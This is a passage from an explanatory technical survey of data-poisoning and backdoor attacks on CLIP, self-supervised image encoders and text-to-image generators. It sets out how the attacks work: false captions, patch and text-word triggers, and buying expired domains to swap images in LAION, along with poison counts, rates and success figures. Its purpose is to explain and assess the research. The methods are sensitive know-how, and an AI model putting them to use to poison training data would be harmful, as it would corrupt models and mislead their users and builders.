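# Poisoning contrastive, self-supervised and text-to-image training

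## How do these models learn, and what can a poisoner change?

Data poisoning means deliberately placing harmful examples in the data used to train a machine-learning model. In the simplest case, the attacker never touches the victim's computers. The victim collects the poisoned data, trains a model as usual, and gets one that goes wrong where the attacker intended. Image models are especially exposed because the largest learn from hundreds of millions of pictures that programs gather from the web and no person has checked.

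Some of these models are encoders, networks that turn an image or a text into a list of numbers called an embedding. Similar inputs should get similar embeddings. Others are generators, which draw a picture from a written prompt. Both kinds get their training signal from pictures' captions or from the pixels themselves, so neither depends on labels from paid annotators. Anyone who can add to the data can therefore change part of that signal.

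### Learning from captions

CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training) is the usual target of attacks on captioned data. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021) describes how OpenAI trained it on 400 million image–caption pairs from the public internet. CLIP has an image encoder and a text encoder that produce embeddings of the same length, so a picture can be compared directly with a sentence.

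Contrastive learning pulls the embeddings of matching items together and pushes those of non-matching items apart. Two items that training treats as matching form a positive pair, and in CLIP these are an image and the caption that came with it. Training proceeds in batches. For a batch of N pairs the program computes N image embeddings and N caption embeddings, scales each to length one, and compares every image with every caption. Of the N × N similarities, N belong to real pairs and the other N² − N to wrong ones. The loss, the quantity that training makes as small as possible, appears in full in Yang, Gao and Mirzasoleiman (2023), in *Robust Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks*. With slightly simpler symbols it reads:

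$$L = -\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\log\frac{\exp(\langle u_j,v_j\rangle/\tau)}{\sum_{k=1}^{N}\exp(\langle u_j,v_k\rangle/\tau)}\;-\;\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\log\frac{\exp(\langle u_k,v_k\rangle/\tau)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}\exp(\langle u_j,v_k\rangle/\tau)}$$

u_j is the embedding of the j-th image in the batch, and v_k is the embedding of the k-th caption. The angle brackets denote the inner product, which is the cosine of the angle between two vectors of length one. The temperature τ is a positive number that controls how strongly differences in similarity count. Each fraction in the first sum is the probability of picking the right caption for an image out of the N captions in the batch. Each fraction in the second sum is the probability of picking the right image for a caption, which is why people call the loss symmetric.

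A batch of three pairs, with invented similarities and τ = 0.1, shows the arithmetic:

| | "a dog on grass" | "a red car" | "a stone bridge" |
|---|---|---|---|
| photograph of the dog | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.00 |
| photograph of the car | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| photograph of the bridge | 0.00 | 0.20 | 0.30 |

Dividing the similarities in the car photograph's row by 0.1 and exponentiating gives 2.72, 7.39 and 2.72, so the right caption has a probability of 7.39/12.83, or 58%. The same calculation for the "a red car" column gives 2.72, 7.39 and 7.39. The right photograph has a probability of only 42% because the bridge photograph is just as close to that caption. The loss over all rows and columns is about 0.38, compared with log 3, or about 1.10, if all nine similarities were equal. The next training step would mainly raise the similarity between the car photograph and its own caption, and lower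 the similarity between the bridge photograph and the car caption.

Real batches are far larger. Radford and colleagues used 32,768 pairs at a time, started τ at 0.07 and let training adjust it. They went through the whole collection 32 times, so a poisoned pair would enter the calculation 32 times. The formula has no term for whether a caption is true. If somebody publishes the car photograph with the caption "a stone bridge", that pair sits on the diagonal like any other, and training pushes the two together.

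### Learning from images alone

Self-supervised learning trains a model on unlabelled data, using a task made from the data itself. *A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations* (Chen, Kornblith and colleagues, 2020) introduced SimCLR, which makes two randomly altered versions, or views, of each image. It crops and enlarges part of the image, distorts the colours and blurs the result. The two views of an image form a positive pair, and the views of all other images in the batch serve as non-matches. The loss has nearly the same form as CLIP's. A batch of N images gives 2N views, and the encoder has to match each view to its partner among the 2N − 1 others.

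The choice of alterations affects what the encoder learns. Chen and colleagues suspect that crops alone are not enough, because two crops of one photograph tend to share their colours, and a network can match them by colour without learning anything about objects. Raising the strength of the colour distortion from one-eighth to full improved the accuracy of a classifier on top of the encoder from 59.6% to 63.2% on ImageNet, a standard collection of about 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 classes. An attacker may be able to exploit the same tendency, because the encoder may learn anything that helps it match two views, whether or not it belongs to the object. Saha, Tejankar and colleagues (2021), in *Backdoor Attacks on Self-Supervised Learning*, suspect that a small patch that always looks the same makes views easy to match.

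Contrastive training benefits from many non-matches, but these take up memory. *Momentum Contrast for Unsupervised Visual Representation Learning* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2019) presented MoCo, which keeps a queue of embeddings from recent batches and compares new images with them. A second copy of the encoder, which changes more slowly, computes the queued embeddings. At each step, its parameters keep 99.9% of their old value and take 0.1% from the encoder in training, which keeps embeddings from different batches comparable.

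BYOL, introduced in *Bootstrap Your Own Latent* (Grill, Strub and colleagues, 2020), trains without non-matches. An "online" network learns to predict the embedding that a "target" network, a slowly updated copy of itself, gives to the other view of the same image. The loss alone would permit collapse, a useless solution in which every image gets the same embedding and every prediction is perfect. Grill and colleagues did not observe collapse, and they hypothesize that an extra prediction stage in the online network, together with the slowly updated target, prevents it.

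Masked autoencoders learn by reconstructing hidden parts of an image, not by matching two views of it. In *Masked Autoencoders Are Scalable Vision Learners*, He, Chen and colleagues (2021) divided each image into patches, hid 75% of them, and ran the encoder on the rest while a small second network rebuilt the missing pixels. After training they discarded the second network and kept the encoder. Adding colour changes to random crops lowered the ImageNet accuracy of a linear classifier on the encoder from 73.5% to 71.9%. A poisoner who relies on the matching of views would have less to exploit here, and Saha and colleagues expected methods that do not pull views together to be harder to backdoor with their attack.

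How much an attacker can change depends largely on who makes the positive pair. CLIP's pairs come from web pages, and the owner of a page chooses both the image and its text. With SimCLR, MoCo and BYOL, the trainer makes both halves of the pair from a single image, so the attacker controls only that image's pixels.

### Putting an encoder to use

An encoder outputs only lists of numbers, called embeddings, so it needs an added component to identify what is in a picture. One option is a linear probe, a simple linear classifier that the user trains on the embeddings of labelled images while keeping the encoder frozen. Researchers also use linear probes to test how good an encoder is.

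Zero-shot classification needs no labelled images, but it needs a text encoder, so it works with CLIP but not SimCLR. The user writes a sentence for each class, such as "a photo of a dog" and "a photo of a cat", and the text encoder turns each sentence into an embedding. The model then assigns an image to the class whose sentence embedding is closest to the image's embedding. The best model of Radford and colleagues reached 76.2% on ImageNet this way, without using any of its 1.28 million labelled training images.

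Both uses extend an attacker's reach. Anyone who builds a classifier or a larger system (a downstream model) on a poisoned encoder inherits its embeddings, even if their own labelled data is clean. But Carlini and Terzis (2021), in *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning*, point out that a poisoner of a contrastive model can only try to control an image's embedding, and must then hope that somebody else's classifier misclassifies it.

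### How a generator ties words to parts of a picture

Many text-to-image generators are latent diffusion models, a design that Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021) set out in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*. An image compressor converts a picture into a much smaller grid of numbers, called the latent, and back. With a reduction factor of eight, a 512 by 512 pixel image becomes a 64 by 64 grid. A text encoder, often CLIP's, turns the prompt into embeddings. Another network, the denoiser, generates the image in latent form.

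In training, the program compresses a captioned picture to its latent z and mixes in random noise ε. A step number t sets the amount of noise, and z_t denotes the mixture. The denoiser receives z_t, t and the embeddings c of the caption, and has to estimate the noise. The loss is the average squared error of that estimate:

$$L = \mathbb{E}\left[\,\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,c)\rVert^2\,\right]$$

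Here ε_θ is the denoiser with its adjustable parameters θ, and 𝔼 is the average over captioned pictures, noise and steps. To make a new picture, the generator starts from pure noise, removes the estimated noise bit by bit, and decompresses the result. The caption is useful because a dog and a cat look alike under heavy noise, and the word "dog" helps the denoiser estimate the noise more accurately.

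In the original design, words reach the picture through layers called cross-attention:

$$\mathrm{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V$$

Q holds one vector for each position in the latent grid. K and V each hold one vector for each token of the prompt, where a token is a word or a piece of one, and d is the length of the vectors in Q and K. The product QKᵀ scores every position against every token. The softmax turns each position's scores into weights that add up to one, and the position receives the weighted average of the vectors in V. Plotting one token's weights across the grid gives a map. In Ding, Li and colleagues (2024), *Understanding Implosion in Text-to-Image Generative Models*, the map for the token "bird" in "a photo of bird" highlights the region where the bird appears.

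Ding and colleagues add that trainers normally keep the image compressor and text encoder fixed, so poisoned captions and pictures change the denoiser. If enough pictures captioned "bird" have the features of chandeliers, cross-attention learns to connect the word with chandeliers, because that connection now gives a better estimate of the noise.

Most leading generators no longer have separate cross-attention layers. According to *TIDE* (2026), a paper on diffusion transformers, they join text and image tokens into one sequence and run a single attention over all of it, as Stable Diffusion 3 does. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *What Concepts Lie Within?*, note that one block of this joint attention, in which image positions draw on words, serves the same function as the earlier cross-attention. A word can therefore still affect a particular part of the picture. Zhang, Chen and colleagues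 also report that many techniques for removing concepts from the older generators do not transfer well to the new ones, which is some reason to be cautious about older poisoning results too.

### What the attacker wants

Attacks on these models have one of four aims. Targeted poisoning makes the model misread one chosen input, such as by taking a particular photograph of a dog for an aeroplane, without changing how it handles other inputs. A backdoor is hidden behaviour that can affect any input, but appears only when the input contains the attacker's trigger, such as a small patch on an image or a word in a prompt. Carlini and Terzis used a checkerboard patch of 16 by 16 pixels, intended to make the model put any picture containing it in a class the attacker chose.

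An attacker may want an image generator to produce the wrong image for an everyday prompt. *Nightshade* (Shan, Ding and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a model that draws cats whenever the prompt contains the word "dog". Here "dog" is the poisoned concept and "cat" is the destination concept. The attack needs no trigger, so it affects every user who asks for a dog.

The remaining aim, that of availability poisoning, is to make the whole trained model perform badly. The corresponding event in a generator is implosion, a general collapse after many concepts have been poisoned at once. Shan and colleagues propose such an attack as a tool for artists and other image owners, who could use it to make unauthorised scraping costly.

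Papers usually report an attack success rate, the share of trials in which the poisoned model does what the attacker wanted, but they differ in what they count as a trial. For targeted poisoning, Carlini and Terzis trained 32 models and measured the fraction that misclassified the chosen image. Saha and colleagues pasted the trigger on test images and counted how many a classifier wrongly put in the attacker's class. Shan and colleagues used a CLIP-based classifier and human viewers to judge whether generated images were correct. Success rates measured in these different ways are not comparable.

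### Poisoned samples and how to count them

Ding and colleagues describe two ways to make a text-to-image model associate the word "bird" with chandeliers. An attacker using dirty-label poison pairs a real photograph of a chandelier with the caption "bird", so the image and caption visibly disagree. Clean-label poison starts with a photograph of a bird and changes its pixels so slightly that it still looks like a bird, but the image compressor maps it to nearly the same latent as a chandelier. The caption looks correct to a person, while the denoiser trains on chandelier features.

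Dirty-label poison is easy to make, and a false caption may attract little notice on a web page, since browsers show an image's alternative text only when the picture fails to load. However, dataset builders commonly use automatic checks for captions that do not fit their images. Clean-label poison is made to pass as an ordinary captioned picture, but it takes more preparation, and Shan and colleagues assume that the attacker has an open-source generator. The distinction does not strictly apply to images without captions, such as the poisoned pictures of Saha and colleagues, which carry a visible patch but have no label to contradict.

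Describing the amount of poison in an attack takes both the poison rate, which is the share of training samples that are poisoned, and the poison count, which is the number of poisoned samples. Carlini and Terzis report attacks with three poisoned pairs among 3 million, a rate of 0.0001%. In a main experiment of Saha and colleagues, about 650 poisoned images made up 0.5% of the data, which implies a training set of only about 130,000 images. The second attack's rate is 5,000 times as high, but its count is only some 200 times as high. If attacking a bigger model trained on a billion images also took a rate of 0.5%, the attacker would need 5 million poisoned images, far more than most could supply. If 650 images were still enough, one person could upload them in an afternoon. An experiment at a single dataset size cannot show whether success depends on the rate or the count. For text-to-image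 generators, even the overall rate can mislead, because any one concept appears in only a small share of the training set (Shan and colleagues call this concept sparsity), and the poison competes mainly with clean images of that concept and related ones.

### Adding data or controlling the training

Everything so far has assumed an attacker who adds data and then waits for the victim to train on it. In Yang and colleagues' version, the attacker can poison at most 1% of the training set and knows the victim's model and settings, but cannot alter the training itself. Saha and colleagues assume a weaker attacker, who knows nothing about the model. Such attackers can affect the model only through the victim's own loss.

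*BadEncoder* (Jia, Liu and Gong, 2021) studies a much more powerful attacker, either a provider of encoders or a third party who tampers with a provider's encoder and republishes it. This attacker starts from a clean encoder and adjusts its parameters directly so that images with the trigger get embeddings like those of the attacker's chosen class, while the embeddings of clean images stay close to what they were. The attack does not involve the victim's data collection, and it succeeds only against people who download an encoder from an untrusted source.

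Papers do not always distinguish these situations. Saha and colleagues define backdoor attacks as a variant of data poisoning and include both releasing poisoned data and sharing a model that the attacker has trained. Shan and colleagues found that earlier backdoors for diffusion models assumed an attacker who could change the denoising steps or the training loss, and that one of them also required poison in half of the dataset. Those backdoors show what a dishonest model publisher can do, but they are not evidence that someone could do the same by putting pictures on the web. A publisher who controls training can also add any data, so attacks that need only poisoned data are open to them too.

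### How poison gets into web data

The simplest route is to post pictures on public pages and wait for a crawler. Shan and colleagues note that trainers regularly update existing models with newly collected images, so the attacker has more than one chance. The attacker can also write the captions, but has no guarantee that anyone will collect the pictures.

Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, found a more dependable way to get poisoned images into a training set. Many large datasets are lists of web addresses and captions, for reasons of storage, privacy and copyright, and each trainer has to download the images. Some of the domain names expire after the list is made, and whoever buys one can put different images at the old addresses. The researchers calculated that controlling 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 of its roughly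 400 million captioned images, would have cost no more than $60.

The captions in such a list stay fixed, so this attacker has to choose addresses whose captions already suit the attack. Carlini and colleagues tested whether that is enough by replacing 1,000 images, 0.00025% of the data, in their own copy and training a CLIP-type model on it. In 60% of cases, the model's zero-shot classification of the target image changed to the attacker's class. This figure is rough because it comes from one model and ten target classes. After the researchers warned them, the maintainers of six of the ten datasets in the study added checks that reveal a changed image, but three large datasets were later released without them. The researchers also searched two datasets for signs of earlier attacks of this kind and found none.

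## How can a few image–caption pairs redirect CLIP?

An attacker who can get images into CLIP's training set can attack the model without new technical ideas. Carlini and Terzis adapted methods that already worked on ordinary classifiers. Their main contribution was to measure how few poisoned pairs an attack needs, and they found that three were sometimes enough for a targeted attack.

### One image, many captions

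To make the model misclassify a chosen photograph, the attacker publishes it several times, each time with a different caption about the wrong class. If the photograph shows a dog and the wrong class is "basketball", one caption might describe a child playing with a basketball and another a player attempting a dunk. Carlini and Terzis found such captions by searching the training set for the class name. Some fitted badly, such as one about a hoop on the side of a house, but most were good enough. They also tried the 80 sentence templates that CLIP's developers wrote for zero-shot classification, an approach that assumes the attacker knows how people will use the model.

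The captions have to vary because CLIP can learn a false pair by changing the caption's embedding instead of the image's. An ordinary classifier has fixed labels, so it can fit a mislabelled image only by changing how it handles the image. CLIP trains both an image encoder f and a text encoder g. When the dog photograph x is paired with a basketball caption c, training raises the inner product ⟨f(x), g(c)⟩ by moving f(x) towards g(c), g(c) towards f(x), or both. The attacker gains only if f(x) moves. If only g(c) moves, one caption gets an odd embedding and the model still recognises the dog.

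With 50 different captions, the photograph gets 50 pulls in roughly the same direction in every pass over the data, towards the region where basketball sentences lie, while each caption gets only one pull towards the dog. The captions also share wording with those of real basketball photographs, and these clean pairs help hold the text embeddings in place. Moving the single image embedding lowers the loss on all 50 poisoned pairs at once. Carlini and Terzis expected training to make this simpler change rather than move 50 text embeddings.

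Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2025) later found some evidence in *ToxicTextCLIP* that variety matters. They generated poisoned captions for 24 target images. The attack succeeded on 18 images (75%) when they used an ordinary text-generation method, and on 23 (96%) when they used a method that favours variety and discarded captions too similar to those already chosen. With so few images, the size of the effect is uncertain, but its direction fits the argument.

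### Three poisoned pairs in three million

Carlini and Terzis trained an open-source version of CLIP, with a ResNet-50 (a standard convolutional network) as its image encoder. They used two training sets, the 3 million captioned web images in Conceptual Captions and a 15-million-image subset of YFCC. They chose random target images from the Conceptual Captions validation set and random wrong classes from ImageNet's 1,000, then added between 1 and 512 poisoned pairs per target. An attack counted as a success only if the trained model put the target in the chosen class, which a random guess would do 0.1% of the time.

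An attack with three poisoned pairs among the 3 million succeeded 40% of the time in zero-shot classification. Training made 30 passes over the data, so the poisoned pairs made up 90 of the roughly 90 million examples processed. An earlier attack on semi-supervised learning, where a model learns from a few labelled images and many unlabelled ones, needed a poison rate of 0.1%, a thousand times as high.

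On YFCC, 15 poisoned pairs among 15 million succeeded 20% of the time, and Carlini and Terzis concluded that the larger dataset was not much harder to poison. The comparison is rough. The success rate was half that on the smaller dataset, even though the poisoned fraction was the same and there were five times as many poisoned pairs. Each success rate comes from 32 models, so the standard errors are about nine percentage points for the smaller dataset and seven for YFCC, and chance could account for part of the difference. The datasets also differ in more than size.

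Carlini and Terzis also tested these targeted attacks on linear probes, which they trained on the embeddings of 50,000 ImageNet photographs. A probe was vulnerable exactly when the zero-shot classifier was. No poisoned model had significantly lower zero-shot accuracy than a clean one, so a routine accuracy test would not have revealed the attack.

### From one photograph to a trigger

To plant a backdoor, the attacker pastes the same small patch on many different photographs and gives each a caption about the target class. The photographs have little in common except the patch, so the encoder can reduce the loss on all of them by learning to associate the patch with the class. After training, any picture with the patch should get an embedding near that class.

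Planting a backdoor takes more poisoned images than a targeted attack. Carlini and Terzis tested 150, 300 and 1,500 patched images in Conceptual Captions, or 0.005%, 0.01% and 0.05% of the data, always with the patch in the upper left corner. With 300, the backdoor worked about 50% of the time in zero-shot classification. A model can carry several targeted attacks at once, but the researchers could plant only one backdoor in each, so they had to train 32 models for every setting, which took about 10,000 GPU-hours in total.

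In some cases, the backdoor worked against the zero-shot classifier but not against a linear probe on the encoder, and the researchers could not explain why. The poison may pull patched images towards sentences about the class, which zero-shot classification compares them with. A linear probe learns its boundaries from images alone, so a patched image could move closer to those sentences without crossing the probe's boundary. The experiments do not test this explanation, but they show that a backdoor that works in zero-shot classification will not necessarily work in every downstream model.

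### A cheaper measure of a backdoor

Repeating the full experiment for every patch size and dataset size would have cost too much, so Carlini and Terzis introduced the backdoor z-score. It measures how much more alike two pictures become, in the encoder's embeddings, when both carry the patch. Writing u ⊕ bd for picture u with the patch added, the score is:

$$z=\frac{\operatorname{mean}\langle f(u\oplus bd),f(v\oplus bd)\rangle-\operatorname{mean}\langle f(u),f(v)\rangle}{\operatorname{sd}\langle f(u),f(v)\rangle}$$

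The means are over pairs of pictures u and v, and sd is the standard deviation of the similarity between ordinary pictures. The paper's printed definition divides by the variance, but its numbers make sense only with the standard deviation. Two ordinary pictures had a typical similarity of 0.1. In a model trained on data with 0.01% poison, two patched pictures had a similarity of 0.78, which Carlini and Terzis describe as five standard deviations higher, so one standard deviation must be about 0.14. Dividing the same gap by the variance would give a score of about 37, while the paper's strong backdoors score between 5 and 6.

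The score varies less from model to model than the success rate does, so eight models per setting were enough. Carlini and Terzis justify the score by showing that the likelihood of two pictures sharing a class grows roughly exponentially with the similarity of their embeddings. However, the score only measures whether patched pictures cluster together, not whether they cluster at the attacker's class. Zero-shot classifiers and linear probes also disagree, which is a reason not to convert the score directly into a success rate.

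### What makes the backdoor stronger or weaker

Dataset size had surprisingly little effect. With 300 patched images, the attack worked about equally well whether the training set held 50,000 pairs or 3 million, although the poison rate fell from 0.6% to 0.01%. With 75 patched images, it held up until the training set reached a million pairs, but weakened at 2 million and 3 million. Carlini and Terzis infer that there is a threshold: once the poison has appeared often enough in training, more clean data does not dilute it. The weakening at 75 images shows that dilution matters below the threshold. The researchers lacked the resources to enlarge their dataset, so the experiment cannot show whether the threshold itself rises with much larger ones.

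Bigger models were easier to backdoor. An encoder with 1 million parameters never learned the backdoor. One with 5 million scored 5.4 in one run and 0.3 in another. At 30 million parameters, every run scored between 5.1 and 5.9. A small network may lack the capacity to learn a rare pattern alongside everything else, in which case larger models would help the attacker. However, the trend comes from encoders that were small even by 2021 standards.

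The patch can be tiny. In 224 by 224 pixel images, a 2 by 2 patch failed, but a 4 by 4 patch, which covers about 0.03% of the image, had some effect. A 16 by 16 patch worked significantly better, and a 32 by 32 patch brought no further gain.

The best placement for the patch depended on the number of poisoned images. With 75, always putting the patch in the same corner gave a z-score of 2.5, while putting it at random positions gave a score near zero. Carlini and Terzis had expected this, because a fixed pattern in a fixed place should be easier to learn. Above about 300 images, random positions gave a much stronger backdoor, which also worked wherever the patch appeared in a new picture.

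### When the attacker cannot write the captions

An attacker who takes over expired web domains can replace the images but must keep the existing captions. Carlini and colleagues tested this on LAION-400M, which is more than 100 times the size of Conceptual Captions. For a class such as "apple", they selected 1,000 entries whose captions contained the word and whose images were hosted on domains that anyone could buy. In their own copy of the data, they replaced all 1,000 images with one unrelated picture. They did this for ten classes, choosing domains that would have cost no more than $1,000 in total.

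The result resembles the attack on Conceptual Captions, since one picture again appears with many captions about the wrong class. The attacker doesn't have to write varied captions because web authors have already written them. Relying on existing captions is more limiting for uncommon subjects, because the researchers could use only classes with at least 1,000 suitable captions on cheap domains.

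To save money, the researchers trained a single model on all the attacks. Its image encoder was a vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches, and training took 32 passes over the data on 16 GPUs. The 60% success rate is based on ten pictures, six of which ended up in the intended class, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 30% to 80%. In the same training data, ten harmless pictures each replaced 1,000 images that the dataset marked as unsafe. The researchers tested these ten with the safety filter from the image generator Stable Diffusion, which compares a picture's CLIP embedding with those of unsafe concepts. The filter wrongly flagged nine of them. The reported rate of 0.00025% covers the poison for one target, while all the poison together made up about 0.005% of the data.

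An automatic check for mismatched captions would not necessarily stop this attack. *LAION-400M* (2021) used CLIP to filter its image–caption pairs and published a similarity score with each one. If an attacker later replaces an image, the old score stays in the list. A trainer would have to compare the downloaded image with its caption again to notice the change.

These results do not settle whether the number of poisoned pairs or their share of the training data matters more. The LAION attack used 1,000 poisoned pairs per target, compared with three in Conceptual Captions. The LAION pairs made up 2.5 times as large a share of the data, and the attack's measured success was only moderately higher. This might suggest that the number of pairs alone does not determine success, but the encoder and captions also differed, and the researchers did not vary the amount of poison at the larger scale.

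### Poisoning the meaning of texts

An attacker may also want to change which images a sentence retrieves. Image search engines can use CLIP to embed a query and return the images with the closest embeddings, so moving the query's embedding is as useful to the attacker as moving an image's.

In *Data Poisoning Attacks Against Multimodal Encoders*, Yang, He and colleagues (2022) studied this kind of search. They took OpenAI's trained CLIP and trained it further, or fine-tuned it, on a smaller, poisoned dataset. Their results therefore show how easily poison can redirect an existing model, but are weaker evidence about poisoning a model from the start. In one test, they used 125 poisoned pairs, or 0.08% of the data, to match captions about sheep with a single photograph of an aeroplane. The photograph appeared among the first ten results for 3% of sheep queries before the attack and 97% afterwards.

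They also linked whole classes, so that sheep queries would bring up aeroplane photographs the model had never seen in training. The share of queries with such a photograph among the first ten results rose from 20% to 94%. On COCO, a larger captioned dataset, a similar attack linked boat queries to dog photographs. It used 1,420 pairs, about 0.24% of the training pairs, and raised the share from 12% to 52%. Ordinary searches stayed about as accurate.

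Some classes were harder to use than others. The poison had less effect when the researchers tried to make queries return pictures of people. They noticed that many photographs labelled as chairs or television screens also showed people, so the dataset contained many more correct pairs about people than its labels suggested, and these pairs counteracted the poison.

Yang, He and colleagues froze one encoder at a time to test which half of CLIP learns the false connection. In their attack from sheep to aeroplanes, an aeroplane appeared in the first ten results for 94% of queries when both encoders could change, 92% when only the image encoder could, and 91% when only the text encoder could. Either encoder can therefore learn the connection almost as well alone as both can together. This supports the concern that led Carlini and Terzis to vary their captions. An attacker can corrupt a search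 engine by changing either encoder, but needs the image encoder to change to make an image classifier fail.

The attack was also fragile. When the researchers fine-tuned the poisoned model on clean data from another collection, the share of successful queries fell from 94% to 3% within 50 training steps. Removing pairs before training if their image and caption embeddings were far apart also worked well, as might be expected for dirty-label poison. Later attackers have chosen their material more carefully. In *MP-Nav*, Zhang, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2025) criticise existing methods for picking concepts at random and present a method that makes such attacks significantly more effective.

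Yao and colleagues moved the caption attack back to pre-training, when the model is trained from scratch. They used a million pairs from Conceptual Captions and, separately, a million from YFCC. Their starting point was that a caption usually describes more than its main object. A caption about a girl leaning on an open refrigerator pulls an image partly towards girls, while one that places the refrigerator among kitchen cupboards pulls it more strongly towards refrigerators. Their system selects captions whose background details suit the target class, then generates more because over half of the ImageNet classes had fewer than 30 usable captions in a collection of a million.

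With 35 poisoned captions for each of 24 target images, the method succeeded on 96% of the images in the model trained on Conceptual Captions. The earlier method of Yang, He and colleagues, which reuses existing captions, succeeded on 63%. On YFCC, the rates were 92% and 67%. Dropping either the selection step or the generation step still left a success rate above 80% on Conceptual Captions, so either step alone gives much of the gain. The poisoned models were slightly less accurate than clean ones, at 32% against 33% on Conceptual Captions and 9% against 11% on YFCC. Accuracy was low even for the clean models because they were trained on little data.

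The same paper describes backdoors triggered by text. The attacker pairs photographs of boats with captions about other things, each ending in the same rare word or stock sentence. Because the captions otherwise differ, the trigger is the most reliable link between them and the boats, just as the patch is in a visual backdoor. With 100 poisoned pairs and the made-up word "zx" as the trigger, a boat was the top search result for 93% of test captions containing the word, compared with 0.4% in a clean model. A short polite sentence asking for good results worked for 99%, though that attack used more boat photographs. Adding the trigger word to randomly chosen captions still worked for 72%, so the attacker does not need to write the captions carefully.

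Text triggers have a practical advantage because captions often pass unchanged from a web page into a dataset, whereas resizing and compression can damage a patch in an image. The caption attack on individual images also still succeeded on about two-thirds to three-quarters of targets on Conceptual Captions when Yao and colleagues applied the defences RoCLIP, CleanCLIP and SafeCLIP. Those tests, too, used models trained on only a million pairs.

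### The distance to the encoders of 2026

Training on large, noisy collections of image–text pairs is still the dominant way to build such encoders, according to *When Does Sharing Work?* (2026). These encoders also have more influence than they did in 2021. In systems that accept both pictures and text, the encoder determines what visual information reaches the language model, as Yang, Tang and colleagues explain in *A Strong Baseline for Evaluating Vision Encoders in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026).

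Training now uses far more data than most of the attack experiments did. *SigLIP 2* (2025) describes a family of encoders trained on 10 billion images and 12 billion texts. The following table gives the scale of the main pre-training attacks. The exposures column shows the number of poisoned pairs per target multiplied by the number of passes over the data.

| Attack | Training pairs | Poisoned pairs per target (rate) | Exposures | Success |
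|---|---|---|---|---|
| One image, Carlini and Terzis | 3 million | 3 (0.0001%) | 90 | 40% |
| One image, Carlini and Terzis | 15 million | 15 (0.0001%) | 450 | 20% |
| Patch backdoor, Carlini and Terzis | 3 million | 300 (0.01%) | 9,000 | about 50% |
| One image, captions fixed, Carlini and colleagues | 400 million | 1,000 (0.00025%) | 32,000 | 60% |
| One image, generated captions, Yao and colleagues | 1 million | 35 (0.0035%) | 350 | 96% |

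Only the LAION test used a dataset close in size to the original CLIP's training set, and it covers only targeted poisoning. The patch backdoor in the table was tested on a dataset less than a hundredth of that size. At the rates in the table, poisoning a dataset of 10 billion images would require 25,000 copies of one picture for the LAION attack and a million patched images for the backdoor. An owner of expired domains might manage the copies, but the patched images would be much harder to arrange. If success depends only on the number of poisoned images, rather than their share of the dataset, the numbers in the table might still be enough.

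How often a model trains on each poisoned pair may also matter. Carlini and Terzis trained their models on every poisoned pair 30 times. SigLIP 2 was trained on 40 billion examples in total, with each image used about four times on average, so each poisoned pair would have fewer chances to take effect. This may protect large models less than it seems, because the targeted attack of Yao and colleagues reached a 50% success rate by the second pass over their million pairs.

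The training loss has also changed in some models. SigLIP encoders use a sigmoid loss, which scores each image–text combination separately instead of making the captions in a batch compete for an image. A poisoned pair still counts as a match, so training should still pull its two halves together, but none of the attacks in the table used this loss. Some newer encoders do not learn by matching images with text. The one in *Let ViT Speak* (2026) learns by generating text, and it outperformed a SigLIP model on most benchmarks when both were trained on the same 2 billion samples. The argument about which of two embeddings will move does not apply directly to such a model.

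The computing power needed for training explains much of the gap between these encoders and the attack experiments. Carlini and Terzis needed about 100 GPU-hours to train one model on Conceptual Captions and 600 on YFCC, and measuring an attack's success rate reliably requires dozens of models. SigLIP 2 was trained on up to 2,048 specialised chips at a time. *Robust Defense Strategies for Multimodal Contrastive Learning* (2025) still tests its backdoor defence on a ResNet-50 trained with the 3 million pairs of Conceptual Captions, and gives limited computing resources as the reason.

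## How does a backdoor form when the data have no labels?

Someone attacking CLIP can attach a false caption to a picture, but SimCLR, MoCo and BYOL train on images alone, so an attacker has no captions or labels to falsify. Saha and colleagues found that an attacker can still connect a trigger with a class by choosing which images get the trigger.

### A patch on one category

The researchers worked mainly with ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet with about 1,300 training images per class. For each attack, they picked one class, such as Rottweilers, and pasted a coloured patch at a random place on half of its images, poisoning about 650 images, or 0.5% of the data. They made the 50-by-50-pixel patch by enlarging a random 4-by-4 grid of coloured pixels, so it looked like a blurred mosaic.

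After self-supervised training, they trained a linear probe on clean labelled images amounting to 1% of the dataset. None of these images carried the patch, so the probe could not learn the trigger from them. They then pasted the patch on all of the roughly 5,000 test images and counted how many from other classes the probe classified as Rottweilers.

With the patch added to the test images, the model with a clean BYOL encoder mistook 32 images for Rottweilers, and the model with a poisoned encoder mistook 966. About 4,950 of the test images show something other than a Rottweiler, so the rate of this error rose from under 1% to about 20%. Without the patch, the poisoned model mistook 44 images for Rottweilers and the clean model 50. The poisoned model's overall accuracy on unpatched images was slightly higher, at 62% against 60%.

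Other targets gave very different results. The count for BYOL was 3,682 when the target was the gas mask but only 289 when it was the vacuum cleaner. Each class had its own patch, so the experiments cannot separate the effect of the class from that of the patch.

### Why training picks up the patch

Saha and colleagues suggest that the patch makes it easy to match two views of an image. Two crops of a Rottweiler can look different, since one may show the head and the other a leg, with different colours, but the patch hardly changes between views. An encoder that detects the patch can match two views that both contain it, and because the patch appears only on Rottweilers, the encoder learns to associate it with them. A patched photograph of a bridge then gets an embedding near those of real Rottweilers, so the probe labels it a Rottweiler.

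A two-dimensional map of the embeddings from MoCo v2, an improved version of MoCo, supports this account. Patched pictures from many classes lay close to the target class in the poisoned model but were scattered in the clean one.

The connection also depends on placing the patch on only one kind of subject. When the researchers patched about 6,500 images from all classes, MoCo v2's accuracy on patched test images fell by about five percentage points. Patching only 650 images of a single class had lowered accuracy by nearly as much on average. In another test, on the full ImageNet, they patched images of ten kinds of cat. Five of the ten classes that the model then assigned most often to patched images were cats, which suggests that a model can associate a patch with a category broader than a single class.

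### How much poison the patch needs

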